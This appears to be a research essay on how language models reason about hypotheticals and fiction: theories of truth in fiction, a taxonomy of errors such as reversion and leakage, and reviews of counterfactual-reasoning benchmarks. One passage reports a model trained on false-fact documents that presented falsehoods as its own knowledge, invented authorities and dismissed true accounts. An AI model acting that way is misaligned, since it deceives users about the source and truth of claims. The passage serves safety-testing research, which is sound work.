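If a user asks what would follow if 2 + 2 were 5, every answer is true on the orthodox view, so a model has to choose one for a reason other than truth. The most informative answer is usually that 2 + 2 could not be 5, with an explanation of what would go wrong if it were. Williamson does this for 5 + 7 = 13, and the same method works here. Subtracting 1 from each side of 2 + 2 = 5 gives 2 + 1 = 4, and subtracting 1 again gives 2 = 3. Two more steps give 1 = 2 and then 0 = 1. A student who got no answers right would then have got one right. Repeatedly adding 1 to both sides of 0 = 1 makes every whole number equal to the next, so we can't give up one fact of arithmetic and keep the rest.

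A model can treat an impossible supposition as describing an impossible world, where a false sum can hold without all of its consequences holding too. In a children's story, a baker who puts two rolls next to two others might find five on the tray, while three and three still make six. The model has to leave some consequences out on purpose, because the story stops making sense if a character subtracts rolls from both sides of the equation. It should decide early which sums go wrong and keep to that decision.

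Many people who ask what would happen if 2 + 2 were 5 probably mean something possible. If the symbol "5" had stood for the number four, "2 + 2 = 5" would be true, but the number of rolls on a tray or the money in a bank account would not change. If an extra object appeared whenever someone put two pairs together, physics would be different but arithmetic would be the same, since the tray would hold 2 + 2 + 1 rolls. In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party can make people believe that two and two make five, which is a supposition about power and belief. A maths student probably means the contradiction, whereas a novelist may mean one of the other readings, and a short answer can cover both.

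### Filling the gaps in a story

A story works like a very long supposition. Arthur Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes has only two nostrils, but readers take it for granted. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, gave two accounts of how readers fill such gaps. Both start from the idea that a storyteller pretends to report known facts, so we should consider worlds where someone tells the same story as known fact.

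- **From the actual world:** a statement is true in the story if it holds in those of these worlds that differ least from the actual world.
- **From shared beliefs:** a statement is true in the story if it holds in those of these worlds that differ least from the world as the story's community of origin believed it to be.

Semeijn (2025) explains in *Common Belief and Make-Believe* that a belief counts as shared only if everyone in the community holds it, everyone believes that everyone holds it, and so on.

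At about the same time, the literary theorist Marie-Laure Ryan formulated the *principle of minimal departure*: readers keep a story's world as close to the actual one as the text allows. If a story mentions a winged horse, they imagine an ordinary horse with wings. Her principle is close to Lewis's account based on the actual world. The philosopher Kendall Walton discusses a similar rule, the Reality Principle.

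The two accounts disagree about the Holmes story "The Adventure of the Speckled Band". Holmes concludes that a viper climbed along a bell rope and killed the victim. The zoologist Carl Gans objected in a 1970 *Scientific American* article, quoted in Futility Closet's *Truth in Fiction* (2014), that a Russell's viper can't make the movements needed to climb a rope. He wrote that either the snake reached its victim by another route or "the case remains open".

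Gans was filling the story's gaps with facts from the actual world. Conan Doyle has Holmes say that the snake climbed the rope, but nothing else in the story confirms it. Since real vipers can't climb ropes, Holmes is mistaken in the worlds closest to ours that fit the story. If we fill the gaps with beliefs that Conan Doyle's readers shared, Holmes is right, because they did not commonly believe that vipers can't climb. A model should give Holmes's explanation to someone who asks how the victim died in the story, and Gans's objection to someone who asks whether the murder could have worked.

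Walton's examples show what is wrong with relying on either account alone. The table includes the viper for comparison.

| Story | Gaps filled from the actual world | Gaps filled from shared beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| "The Speckled Band" | The viper did not climb the rope | Holmes is right |
| Sailors venture far out to sea, in a story from a society that believes the Earth is flat | They are in no danger of falling off | They could fall off the edge |
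| "Goldilocks and the Three Bears" | Neil Armstrong walked on the Moon | No one has walked on the Moon |
| A story from a society that approves of slavery, which doesn't discuss whether slavery is just | Slavery is unjust | Slavery is just |

Walton thought that adding the Moon landing to "Goldilocks" was harmless, since readers don't need to think about it. Putting the sailors on a round Earth is worse, because it ruins the adventure. Semeijn reports that Walton expected shared beliefs to give the better answer in most conflicts, with a possible exception for moral questions such as slavery. Lewis didn't choose between his two accounts.

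### Dragons, zombies and contradictory wounds

Neither account explains why readers expect a dragon in a story about knights to breathe fire even if the author never mentions fire. Worlds without fire-breathing animals are closer to ours, and the author's community need not believe in dragons. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, suggested that readers combine what they have learned from different stories, much as historians combine sources. He added that Holmes could arguably have solved the murders in Agatha Christie's *The A.B.C. Murders* sooner than Poirot. A user who asks a model for a story in which the two detectives meet is relying on it to combine stories in the same way.

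Genre can also determine what kind of world a story describes. In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend gives the example of Henry James's *The Turn of the Screw*. James intended it as a ghost story, but some critics read the ghosts as the narrator's delusions. A deluded narrator departs less from reality than ghosts do, so a strict rule of minimal departure would wrongly exclude James's own reading.

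Friend still thinks readers start by assuming that everything true in the actual world is true in a story, unless something about the work excludes it. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, the Earth is a computer that intelligent mice designed. Human psychology might be different if that were really so, and readers who reasoned this way couldn't explain why the hero is upset. Friend avoids this problem by treating each exclusion as local, so learning about the Earth's origins gives readers no reason to give up what they know about people. She argues that genre conventions are too narrow to replace this starting point, because even in fairy tales most rocks and trees are ordinary.

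She also objects to relying only on shared beliefs. To understand a reference to a Tudor event in Hilary Mantel's historical novel *Wolf Hall*, a reader should look up what happened rather than ask what most people believe about it.

Some details remain open under any of these rules. Jonathan Swift apparently never gave the colour of Gulliver's eyes, so readers may imagine them as blue or brown, but neither is true in the story. Shakespeare's text doesn't settle how many children Lady Macbeth had, a case Ryan discusses in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*. A reader absorbed in the play treats the number as an unreported fact, while a critic can say there is no such fact. So a model writing a sequel to *Macbeth* can choose a number, but it shouldn't give that number to a student who asks about Shakespeare's play.

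A story can also contradict itself. Dr Watson's war wound is in his shoulder in one Holmes story and in his leg in another. If we reasoned from both statements in the usual way, anything would follow, just as it does from 2 + 2 = 5. Lewis instead divides the text into consistent parts and works out what is true in each. He first counted a statement as true in the whole only if it was true in every part, but that rule loses some of what the author explicitly wrote. He later preferred to count whatever is true in at least one part. It is then true in the stories that Watson was wounded in the shoulder, and also true that he was wounded in the leg, but not that he had both wounds. A model that continues a user's own inconsistent story could follow either version or ask which the user wants, but it shouldn't reconcile them by inventing a new fact, such as a second wound.

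### What readers carry into a story

Deena Skolnick Weisberg and Joshua Goodstein tested in 2009 which real-world facts people think are true in a story. Participants read three short stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic. They then judged whether various facts that the stories never mentioned were also true in them. Friend summarises the results:

- In the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical facts, such as 2 + 2 = 4, and of the scientific facts, such as that people have hearts.
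- In the less realistic stories, they accepted mathematical facts at the same rate, but only about half of the scientific ones.
- Even in the least realistic story, they accepted more than a quarter of the facts about social conventions, such as that it is rude to pick one's nose.

Overall, participants were least likely to accept facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as that Washington, D.C., is the capital of the United States. Friend takes these results as evidence that readers start from reality. The results fit a strict rule of minimal departure less well, since under that rule readers would keep every fact a story doesn't contradict, and none of the stories contradicted any of these facts. Participants seem to have treated one strange event as a reason to expect others, particularly in matters of science.

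Readers also use their knowledge of the world as they read, without being asked to. In a 1992 experiment by Morton Ann Gernsbacher and colleagues, participants read about Tom, who steals money from the shop where his friend Joe works and later learns that Joe has lost his job over it. They then read a sentence that mentioned Tom's guilt faster than one that mentioned his pride, although the story hadn't described his feelings.

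It takes readers a moment to set this knowledge aside. In an eye-tracking study described in *Expecting the unexpected*, people read about Harry Potter using a microwave either to heat some tough bread or to "teach" it. No Harry Potter book or film involves teaching bread, yet "teach" slowed readers only when their eyes first reached it, not in later measures of reading. Other studies have found different patterns. Setting knowledge aside seems to be harder for children. *Children's and adults' use of fictional discourse and semantic knowledge for prediction* tracked people's eye movements as they listened to fantastical stories and found that seven-year-olds were less able to do it than adults.

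Working out the consequences of a changed law is difficult for adults too. In 1998 Arthur Graesser and colleagues asked people to read chapters of Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, in which time runs in a circle, goes backwards or stands still. Friend reports that most readers correctly judged statements that followed from the ordinary behaviour of time. When a statement followed from the altered behaviour, only readers with literary training did better than guessing.

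## When is an answer to a hypothetical hallucinated or incoherent?

An answer to a hypothetical can be wrong even though the events it describes never happened. In the same way, a reader misreads a chapter of *Einstein's Dreams* if they forget that time runs backwards in it. The usual test for a language model's falsehoods doesn't detect this kind of error.

People usually say that a model *hallucinates* when it fluently states something untrue. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word acquired this meaning. Machine translation researchers first used it for output unrelated to the source text. In work on summaries, it meant anything the document didn't support, even if it was true. Once models answered questions without a document, it increasingly meant a claim that is false about the actual world.

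Suppose a user asks, "What if Mount Everest were 1,000 metres lower?" A good answer is that Everest would be 7,849 metres high and that K2, at 8,611 metres, would be the world's highest mountain. Some fact-checking methods can mark this answer wrong because they break it into short claims, and "K2 is the world's highest mountain" is false outside the hypothetical. An answer that described the real Everest instead would pass the same check.

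Liu and colleagues propose judging claims against a stated *reference world*, which could be a document, a database or a position in a chess game. The evaluator must also state which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and an answer is hallucinated if any of its claims is false. For example, suppose a text says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is correct if the reference world is the actual world, but not if it is the text.

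The reference world for a hypothetical consists of the supposition and the background facts that should stay. This suggests a different test:

A statement in the answer is acceptable if the supposition, together with the facts the model should keep, supports it, or if the answer labels it as invented.

The second half of the test is necessary because a hypothetical leaves so much unknown. If a model says that climbers would have reached the top of the lower Everest in 1938, the supposition doesn't rule this out, so it isn't a hallucination on Liu and colleagues' definition. But a reader would assume the model had some reason for the date. The model can avoid this problem by writing "Let's say a British party reached the top in 1938". It should add "probably" when a consequence is only likely, such as fewer climbers visiting Nepal.

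Evaluators who apply the test must still decide which facts to keep. Liu and colleagues accept that these decisions can be subjective, and ask evaluators to state them so that others can interpret the scores.

### Six wrong answers about Everest

The table shows five ways of getting the Everest question wrong.

| Error | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | Answers from the actual world in spite of the supposition | "Everest is the world's highest mountain, at 8,849 metres." |
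| Over-editing | Changes a fact that the supposition gives no reason to change | "Everest would be 7,849 metres high and K2 would be 7,611." |
| Under-propagation | Leaves unchanged a fact that the supposition should change | "Everest would be 7,849 metres high, and still the highest mountain in the world." |
| Premise drift | Accepts the supposition at first and departs from it later | The answer starts with a 7,849-metre Everest, but a few paragraphs later its climbers are gasping for air at 8,500 metres, just below the summit. |
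| Leakage | Treats the supposition as true after the hypothetical has ended | The user moves on to preparing a pub quiz and asks for the world's highest mountain. The model answers "K2". |

Under-propagation and premise drift can look alike. Putting climbers at 8,500 metres is premise drift, because it contradicts the supposition itself. An answer that calls Everest "still the highest mountain" shows under-propagation, since it contradicts a consequence of the supposition that we find by comparing Everest with K2.

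Whether lowering K2 is an error depends on the rest of the answer. Both mountains exist because India collided with Asia, so a model that backtracks and explains Everest's lower height by a weaker collision could reasonably lower K2 too. But a model that lowers K2 without explanation has changed the user's question.

A sixth kind of wrong answer cites a made-up source as if it were real, such as "Nepal would lose 60% of its climbing income, according to a 2021 study by its tourism ministry" when there is no such study. The loss of income is hypothetical, but the study is presented as real, so the ordinary test for hallucination applies to it. The user supposed only that the mountain was lower, not that anyone had researched the effects. A model could still quote an imaginary newspaper from a world where Everest is lower, as long as readers can tell that the newspaper is part of the story.

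Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination*, make a similar distinction in their scoring. A reply that begins "If we accept that 1 + 1 = 1, then..." doesn't count as adopting the falsehood, as long as the model doesn't endorse it. Replies that make up new justifications for the falsehood get the worst score.

Models normally seem to say where a premise came from. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts into the prompts of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. When the unmodified model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as the source. They wanted a model for safety tests that would believe the facts, so they trained versions of it on documents that treated thousands of false facts as true. One trained model presented a new false fact as its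 own knowledge, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the true account as outdated. This would be useful in their safety tests, but a user who asks a what-if question needs the model to attribute the premise to the prompt.

### Contradictions and gaps

The standard route up Everest from Nepal crosses the South Col, a pass about 7,900 metres above sea level. If a user asks what climbing Everest would be like if it were 7,849 metres high, a model might write that climbers would spend their last night at the col and then go up to the summit, even though the summit would be lower than the col. A careful reader can notice this contradiction if the answer gives both heights.

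Some contradictions appear only when we compare answers to different questions. Suppose a user asks about a world where Everest isn't the highest mountain. When asked which mountain would be the highest, the model answers K2. When asked later who would have been the first to stand on the highest point on Earth, it answers Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay, who climbed Everest. These answers can't both be right, but a test that grades each one separately might not reveal that the model has no consistent picture of the hypothetical.

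Researchers have found similar inconsistencies in related tasks. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model on documents in which gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) reports that most models can correctly identify what a character in a scene can know, yet use facts hidden from that character when speaking in the role.

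Comparisons are particularly vulnerable to inconsistent background assumptions. If a user asks how many climbers Nepal would attract with the real Everest and then with the lower one, a model could give two believable figures but assume cheap flights only in the second. The difference between the figures would then be partly due to the flights. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the same point about systems that simulate the results of different actions. If background factors silently change between two simulations, the simulations differ in more than the action.

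As with the smartphones, answers from separate conversations can differ without either being wrong. The model may attribute Everest's lower height to erosion in one conversation and to a weaker collision between tectonic plates in another.

A hypothetical can also have gaps without being incoherent. *Models, myths, dreams, and Cheshire cat grins* (Armstrong, 2020) discusses how people combine features that never occur together. It starts with a simple model that records whether there is a cat, how many legs it has and whether it is grinning. In reality, if there is no cat, there are no legs and no grin. But a neural network that has learned to detect each feature separately could report a grin without a cat.

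People do something similar on purpose. The Egyptian god Anubis has a human body and a jackal's head, and nobody needs to know how the two join. Armstrong suggests that flying is more essential to a dragon than having wings, so people accept wingless dragons that fly "by magic". Dreams contain stranger combinations, such as a mother who is also a wolf, that bewilder us when we wake up. A commenter on the post suggests that people combine small mental models as long as these don't contradict each other. We can imagine a spinning rubber wine glass because texture, shape and motion don't conflict, but we can't imagine a rock that is both falling and stationary.

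These are informal ideas without an experiment behind them, but they fit the finding that people answer questions about a hypothetical device without working out all of its parts. They also suggest a reasonable standard for models, that an answer is incoherent only if it says things that can't all be true. An answer that never mentions the South Col leaves a harmless gap. If the user then asks about the route, the model can lower the col along with the summit, or keep its height and send the climbers another way.

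### Questions with no agreed answer

The test assumes that somebody can say which facts to keep, but Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that often nobody can. *Model editing* means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to some question, for example after a singer releases a new album. Ideally, the model's other answers change wherever they should and nowhere else. The paper lists twelve unsolved problems with this goal, several of which resemble problems with hypotheticals.

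Hase and colleagues describe the *problem of many possible worlds*. If Barack Obama and the former Canadian prime minister Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. Hase and colleagues see no clear answer to what probability a model edited to treat them as compatriots should give to "American" when asked for Obama's nationality. They point out that the problem is common. For example, if Britain's prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, the model would have many other possible homes to choose from and little reason to prefer any of them.

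This is less of a problem for a supposition in a prompt, because the model can say that the wording doesn't favour either country. "They might both be American or both Canadian, depending on whose life you change" fully answers the user's question. A model that confidently replied "Canadian" would be claiming more than the supposition supports. An evaluator can grade both replies without deciding which country is correct.

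Suppose the Moon were made of cheese. Hase and colleagues write that this would have consequences for the history of the solar system that we could hardly begin to list. An edited model would have to be able to answer any question a user might ask about them, such as whether the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and told the public it was rock.

A model answering a hypothetical only has to address what the user asks, and some questions have definite answers once we choose what to hold fixed. Suppose a user asks how the tides would change if the Moon were made of cheese, which is about a third as dense as the real Moon. If the Moon kept its size and orbit, its mass and the tides it raises would both fall to about a third of what they are now. If it kept its mass and orbit instead, the tides would stay the same, but the Moon would be about 45% wider. Both answers ignore what the Moon's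 gravity would do to the cheese. Nobody can say what the Apollo astronauts would have brought back without inventing a history for the cheese, so a model should present that part as a story.

The *problem of background beliefs* is that the right conclusion can depend on what someone already believes. Hase and colleagues illustrate it with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects remain unseen. If every raven so far has been black and the apple is the last unseen object in the world, seeing it proves that all ravens are black. If billions of objects remain unseen, the apple is almost no evidence at all. Two people who disagree about that number can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same apple.

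Much the same problem arises with prompts. A model that wrongly ranks Kangchenjunga as the second-highest mountain will answer that Kangchenjunga would be the highest if Everest were lower. The model reasons correctly about the hypothetical but starts from a false premise about the actual world. A fair test should first ask each model for the relevant real facts, as Asai and colleagues did when they tested models' ability to ignore recent events. Some answers will still differ. Two models that get these facts right may give different estimates of how many climbers come to Nepal only because Everest is the highest mountain, and so of how much income the country would lose.

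Hase and colleagues also complain that edits come without context, such as a conversation or a source. A prompt usually supplies some context, and a user can add more. For each of their false facts, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs about a world where it was true, partly to settle questions such as whether inverse-cube gravity would change the length of a year, but few users would write that much.

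A researcher who needs a definite standard can build a small world in which every relevant fact is known. Hase and colleagues trained a model from scratch on sentences about people and places. The sentences followed set rules; for example, where people studied made certain jobs more likely. The researchers could then calculate what an ideal reasoner would conclude after each edit to the model, and the edited models' probabilities consistently differed from the ideal reasoner's. A test of hypotheticals could work the same way if the prompt stated all the relevant facts and rules, but it would show little about how models handle the open-ended questions people usually ask.

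### Does a supposition outlast the hypothetical?

There is little direct evidence on leakage. The obvious test would be to have a model answer a hypothetical, change the subject as a user would, and then ask a question that the model would get wrong if it were still assuming the hypothetical. Recent studies have run similar tests, but not this exact one.

Two of the papers contain useful test designs. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) gives a model the sentence "The capital of France is London" and asks for the capital, with an instruction to follow either the sentence or prior knowledge. A model that says "Paris" when told to follow the sentence has reverted, and one that says "London" when told to follow prior knowledge has shown something like leakage. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) uses follow-up questions whose answers should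 depend on whether a model believes a false claim it made earlier. This test is harder to pass by recognising the original topic.

The closest behavioural results are from *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026), which tested seven open models on multiple-choice questions. Each conversation first mentioned a wrong answer in one of several ways. The user then asked the model to ignore what came before and answer from factual knowledge.

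| Before the reset | Model then chose the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| No mention of the wrong answer | 9.9% |
| Quoted as an earlier user's claim, with a warning not to treat it as evidence | 15.1% |
| Described as unsupported or incorrect | 17.9% |
| Described as something that some people mention | 27.7% |
| User insisted on it with growing confidence | 41.2% |

A supposition is most like the quoted claim and the claim described as incorrect, because the user isn't presenting it as true. These claims raised the error rate by 5 to 8 percentage points. A long hypothetical might have a larger effect, since the model would have written paragraphs that assume the supposition. But the models tested were small and are now several generations old. A user's retraction rarely restored their normal behaviour, but deleting the conversation did.

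False statements may affect a model's answer even when they are irrelevant to the question. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found that a statement such as "Japan is in Africa" distracts a model from an unrelated question more than "Japan is in Asia" does.

Giovanny and colleagues tested newer models in the summer of 2026 by inserting false premises into conversations and continuing for ten more turns. GPT-5.4 Mini never adopted a false premise. GLM-4.5-Air adopted one in 182 of 500 conversations and returned to the truth in 94.5% of those. Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite adopted one in 264, and in about a quarter of those it had not returned to the truth by the end. Most of the premises were presented as true, sometimes with apparent authority, so the results show how easily models are misled and probably overstate how often a model would mistake an openly hypothetical premise for fact. *Accumulating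 Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also found large changes after long conversations, but in models' opinions on moral and political questions.

Labelling something as fiction seems to help a model keep track of what is true. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern in the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 that separates true answers from false ones. They then replayed a role-play in which a model talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. On questions related to the role-play, the pattern reversed, and false answers looked true. The pattern hardly changed for basic science questions, and the effect was much weaker when the model had read a science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction.

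Slocum and colleagues' results also support this. Llama 3.3 70B used false facts from its prompt in practical tasks, but it often gave them up when another model argued against them, and its internal activity still distinguished them from things it had learned as true. They counted this as a failure because they wanted the model to believe the false facts. This behavior is closer to what a user needs for a hypothetical, although a model that still represents K2 as the second-highest mountain could give the wrong answer for the pub quiz.

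## Do models follow a premise that contradicts what they learned?

Reversion is the most obvious way to get a hypothetical wrong. A user asks a model to suppose that Everest is 1,000 metres lower, and the model still calls it the world's highest mountain. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving a model a premise that contradicts its training and asking a question whose answer depends on that premise. They then compare its accuracy on this question and on a matching one where the premise is true. The gap shows how much the contradiction lowers accuracy if the questions are otherwise equally hard, but in practice they often aren't.

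### Vegetarian cats and base 9

In *Counterfactual reasoning*, Jiaxuan Li, Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger tested five models in 2022. One item starts "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" and then turns to what families would feed their cats. The researchers compared the probabilities each model gave to "cabbages" and "fish" as the next word. In their larger set of sentences, GPT-3 favoured the word that fitted the supposition 71% of the time, compared with 15% when given only the sentence about feeding cats.

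A model could pass this test just because "cabbages" often appears near "vegetarians". The researchers therefore kept the supposition but began the next sentence with "In reality", which makes "fish" the right word. GPT-3 then favoured "cabbages" only 28% of the time. RoBERTa, an older model, fell only from 61% to 57%, and GPT-2 from 54% to 52%, so these two had mostly been responding to the word "vegetarians". The researchers also found that models followed a supposition more strongly when they had learned the real facts it changed better. They suggest this is because the training data contains more text about such subjects, including more hypotheticals.

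Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so that 14 + 15 is 30. They also used a simple test to check that the model understood the new rule. For base 9, they asked it to name the number after a given one, such as 20 after 18. The table shows some results for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 when it reasoned step by step.

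| Task | Change | Accuracy, usual rules | Accuracy, changed rules | Passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | Base 9 instead of base 10 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Working out what a Python program does | Lists count from 1 instead of 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judging whether chess openings are legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Judging whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 98.8% | 82.7% | 97.4% |

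The check helps us tell whether GPT-4 ignored the new rule or accepted it but failed to apply it. GPT-4 usually passed the check, so the second explanation is more likely. In chess, for instance, it could always say where the knights and bishops now stood, but its judgements about the openings were little better than guesses.

Most of these tasks show how well a model can depart from a habit rather than a belief, since base 9 arithmetic doesn't contradict any fact. GPT-4 did better in base 8 (60%) and base 16 (74%), which are common in computing, than in base 9, but 16 worked examples raised its base 9 score to 88%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may make a task inherently harder. The logic task avoids most of these problems because the steps of the argument stay the same and only the truth of the premises changes. It also had the smallest gap of the four.

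### Rain that makes deserts grow

Yamin and colleagues, who wrote the question about Paris and the Eiffel Tower, tested premises about cause and effect. Their paper has several versions with different titles and text, and these results come from the February 2026 version. In each prompt, they told a model to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether some event causes a further one. The answer was always yes or no, so guessing would score 50%. They tested GPT-4o, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and GPT-5 (Thinking), a reasoning model.

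| The premise | Example | Question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats something the model knows | Heavy rain causes flooding | Does heavy rain damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | Does heavy rain improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | Does heavy rain help cacti grow? | Near 50% |
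| Has nothing to do with the question | Fatty food causes heart attacks | Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly 100% for GPT-5 |

When the premise contradicted their knowledge, the models did about as well as random guessing. Their answers switched between following the premise and reverting to the facts they had learned. Step-by-step reasoning didn't solve the problem for GPT-4o, and the paper doesn't describe GPT-5 as an exception.

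The score for new information is also surprisingly low, since nothing in a model's training covers what Timmy eats when it rains. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a model has a weak expectation that rain does *not* make children eat vegetables, so this premise is a milder contradiction.

The question about cacti is a flawed test item because both "yes" and "no" are reasonable answers. The expected answer is presumably "yes", which holds fixed that deserts suit cacti. But that fact may not still be true under the supposition, because cacti do well in deserts that are dry. If heavy rain made deserts expand, the new desert would presumably be wet, and cacti might rot in it. Other items probably have the same problem, because a language model wrote the contradictory premises by giving events the opposite of their usual effects. The instructions for this step give the example of obesity causing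 weight loss. Under that premise, it is hard to say whether obesity would raise a person's blood pressure, since the premise removes some of the usual reasons and leaves others.

The basic prompt also told the models to "Feel free to extrapolate beyond the given context", which could encourage them to bring in real-world facts that count against the premise. I therefore treat the near-chance score as good evidence that these models handled such premises inconsistently, but not as an estimate of how often they ignored them.

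Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 160 examples with step-by-step explanations. Its accuracy rose to about 90% when the premise added something new, but hardly improved when the premise contradicted what it had learned. Fine-tuning also made GPT-4o better at disregarding irrelevant premises, but made Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, worse at it.

### A shortcut in a small model

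Companies train their models to be factually accurate, and Yamin and colleagues suspected that this makes the models less likely to follow a false premise. To avoid this complication, they trained small transformers (the kind of neural network behind most language models) from scratch on facts about made-up entities connected by made-up relations.

The training data resembled the Paris example. It included every one-step fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or that Paris is in France, and some of the two-step facts that follow, such as that the tower is in France. Training continued until the network could work out two-step facts that were not in the training data.

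The researchers next fine-tuned the network to answer two-step questions that came with a counterfactual premise. The premise changed the first step in a third of the examples, changed the second step in another third, and was irrelevant in the rest. The network quickly learned the shortcut of repeating whatever entity the premise introduced. When the question is which country the Eiffel Tower is in, this shortcut correctly gives Italy if the premise moves Paris to Italy, but it wrongly gives Canada if the premise moves New York to Canada.

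With more fine-tuning, accuracy fell on the questions where this shortcut works. The network never did well when the premise was irrelevant, although it had seen as many of these examples as of the others. It had learned to use the premise but not to recognise when it mattered. A test with only questions like the one about Italy would have missed this and given the network a high score early on.

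Fine-tuning can make a network forget what it learned before, so as a control, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the network to write out the steps behind ordinary two-step facts, with no counterfactual premise. It reached 100% accuracy, so the difficulty came from the counterfactual questions rather than from fine-tuning in general.

Including counterfactual questions in the original training worked much better. Accuracy approached 100% even on the kind of question where the network did worst, and did so sooner when a special marker identified the counterfactual questions. Yamin and colleagues caution that such training can reduce accuracy on factual questions.

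The small networks and the commercial models failed in opposite ways. The networks applied irrelevant premises, while GPT-4o and GPT-5 handled those well but had trouble with contradictory ones. Yamin and colleagues attribute the difference to training for factual accuracy, which only the commercial models had. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because the models also differ enormously in size and answered different kinds of question.

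### Valid arguments with false conclusions

A model can also make mistakes when the prompt contains all the information it needs. The argument "all pigs are birds, and all birds can fly, so all pigs can fly" is *valid*, meaning that its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. A person who calls it invalid because pigs can't fly is showing what psychologists call *belief bias*.

In *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond*, Joishy, Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) tested models for the same bias with CounterLogic, a set of 1,800 arguments. They built the arguments from nested categories, such as Siamese cats, cats and felines. Putting the narrower category first gives a true statement, such as "All cats are felines", and reversing the order gives a false one, such as "All felines are cats". Half of the arguments are valid, and half have a conclusion that agrees with the facts. An argument's validity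 doesn't determine whether its conclusion is true, so a model that judges arguments by their conclusions will often be wrong.

Researchers tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model o3-mini, on CounterLogic and five other collections of reasoning problems. They told the models to rely only on the premises and to ignore whether the premises were true. Across all six collections, the models were right 72% of the time when the conclusion agreed with the facts and 58% when it didn't. This comparison covers only valid arguments, so the models rejected correct reasoning more often when its conclusion was false.

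The size of the gap depended on the form of the argument. It was small for simple forms, such as "if A, then B; A is true; so B is true", but over 30 percentage points for two forms that involve negation. One of these is "A or B is true; A is not true; so B is true", as in "Either pigs are fish or pigs are birds. Pigs are not fish. So pigs are birds." Making an argument longer had little effect on the gap, which suggests that the models weren't simply losing track of the premises.

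Joishy and colleagues also tried a remedy they call Flag and Reason. They first ask the model whether a statement in the argument, such as its conclusion, is true in reality. After the model answers, they ask whether the conclusion follows. This halved the average gap, from 14 points to 7, and raised overall accuracy by 4 points. When they put both questions into a single prompt, the benefit disappeared. They think the separate first step helps a model keep what it knows apart from what it is supposed to assume. With Flag and Reason, the steps in the models' written reasoning that most affected the answer were more often planning and working out the answer, and less often recalling facts or expressing uncertainty.

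The first version of the paper, *If Pigs Could Fly* (2025), reported a gap of 27 points, which a similar prompt narrowed to 11. The revised figures are smaller, but the pattern is the same.

### Is judging an argument like imagining a world?

CounterLogic tests whether a model can set aside what it knows about cats. Answering a hypothetical takes an overlapping but different skill, because the model has to set aside some of what it knows and use the rest.

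Replacing the real words with invented ones shows the difference. "All blips are dronks, and all dronks can fly, so all blips can fly" is as valid as the argument about pigs, so a model could get a perfect score on validity by treating every word as a meaningless symbol. But answering "If blips were dronks, could they fly?" requires knowing what blips and dronks are.

"If pigs were birds, could they fly?" is a question of this second kind, and its answer depends on which facts we hold fixed. Most birds fly, but heavy ones such as ostriches don't, and a full-grown pig is heavier than an ostrich. If we keep the weight of pigs fixed, they probably couldn't fly. If we suppose instead that pigs would have evolved as birds usually do, they might be light enough to fly. The argument about pigs doesn't require this choice, because one of its premises states that all birds can fly.

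The instruction to ignore real-world facts is right for judging validity, but in a hypothetical it would also rule out facts that should stay, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. A good score on CounterLogic is therefore weak evidence that a model can handle hypotheticals. A poor score is stronger evidence that it can't, because a model that rejects a false conclusion even when the prompt states premises that prove it will probably have the same trouble when a user states a supposition and leaves most of the reasoning to the model.

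### Familiar documents with unfamiliar details

Models may score lower on questions with false premises only because those questions are harder. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by writing each question once and changing only the details. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then produced ten fictitious versions of each text, with invented people, places, dates and numbers.

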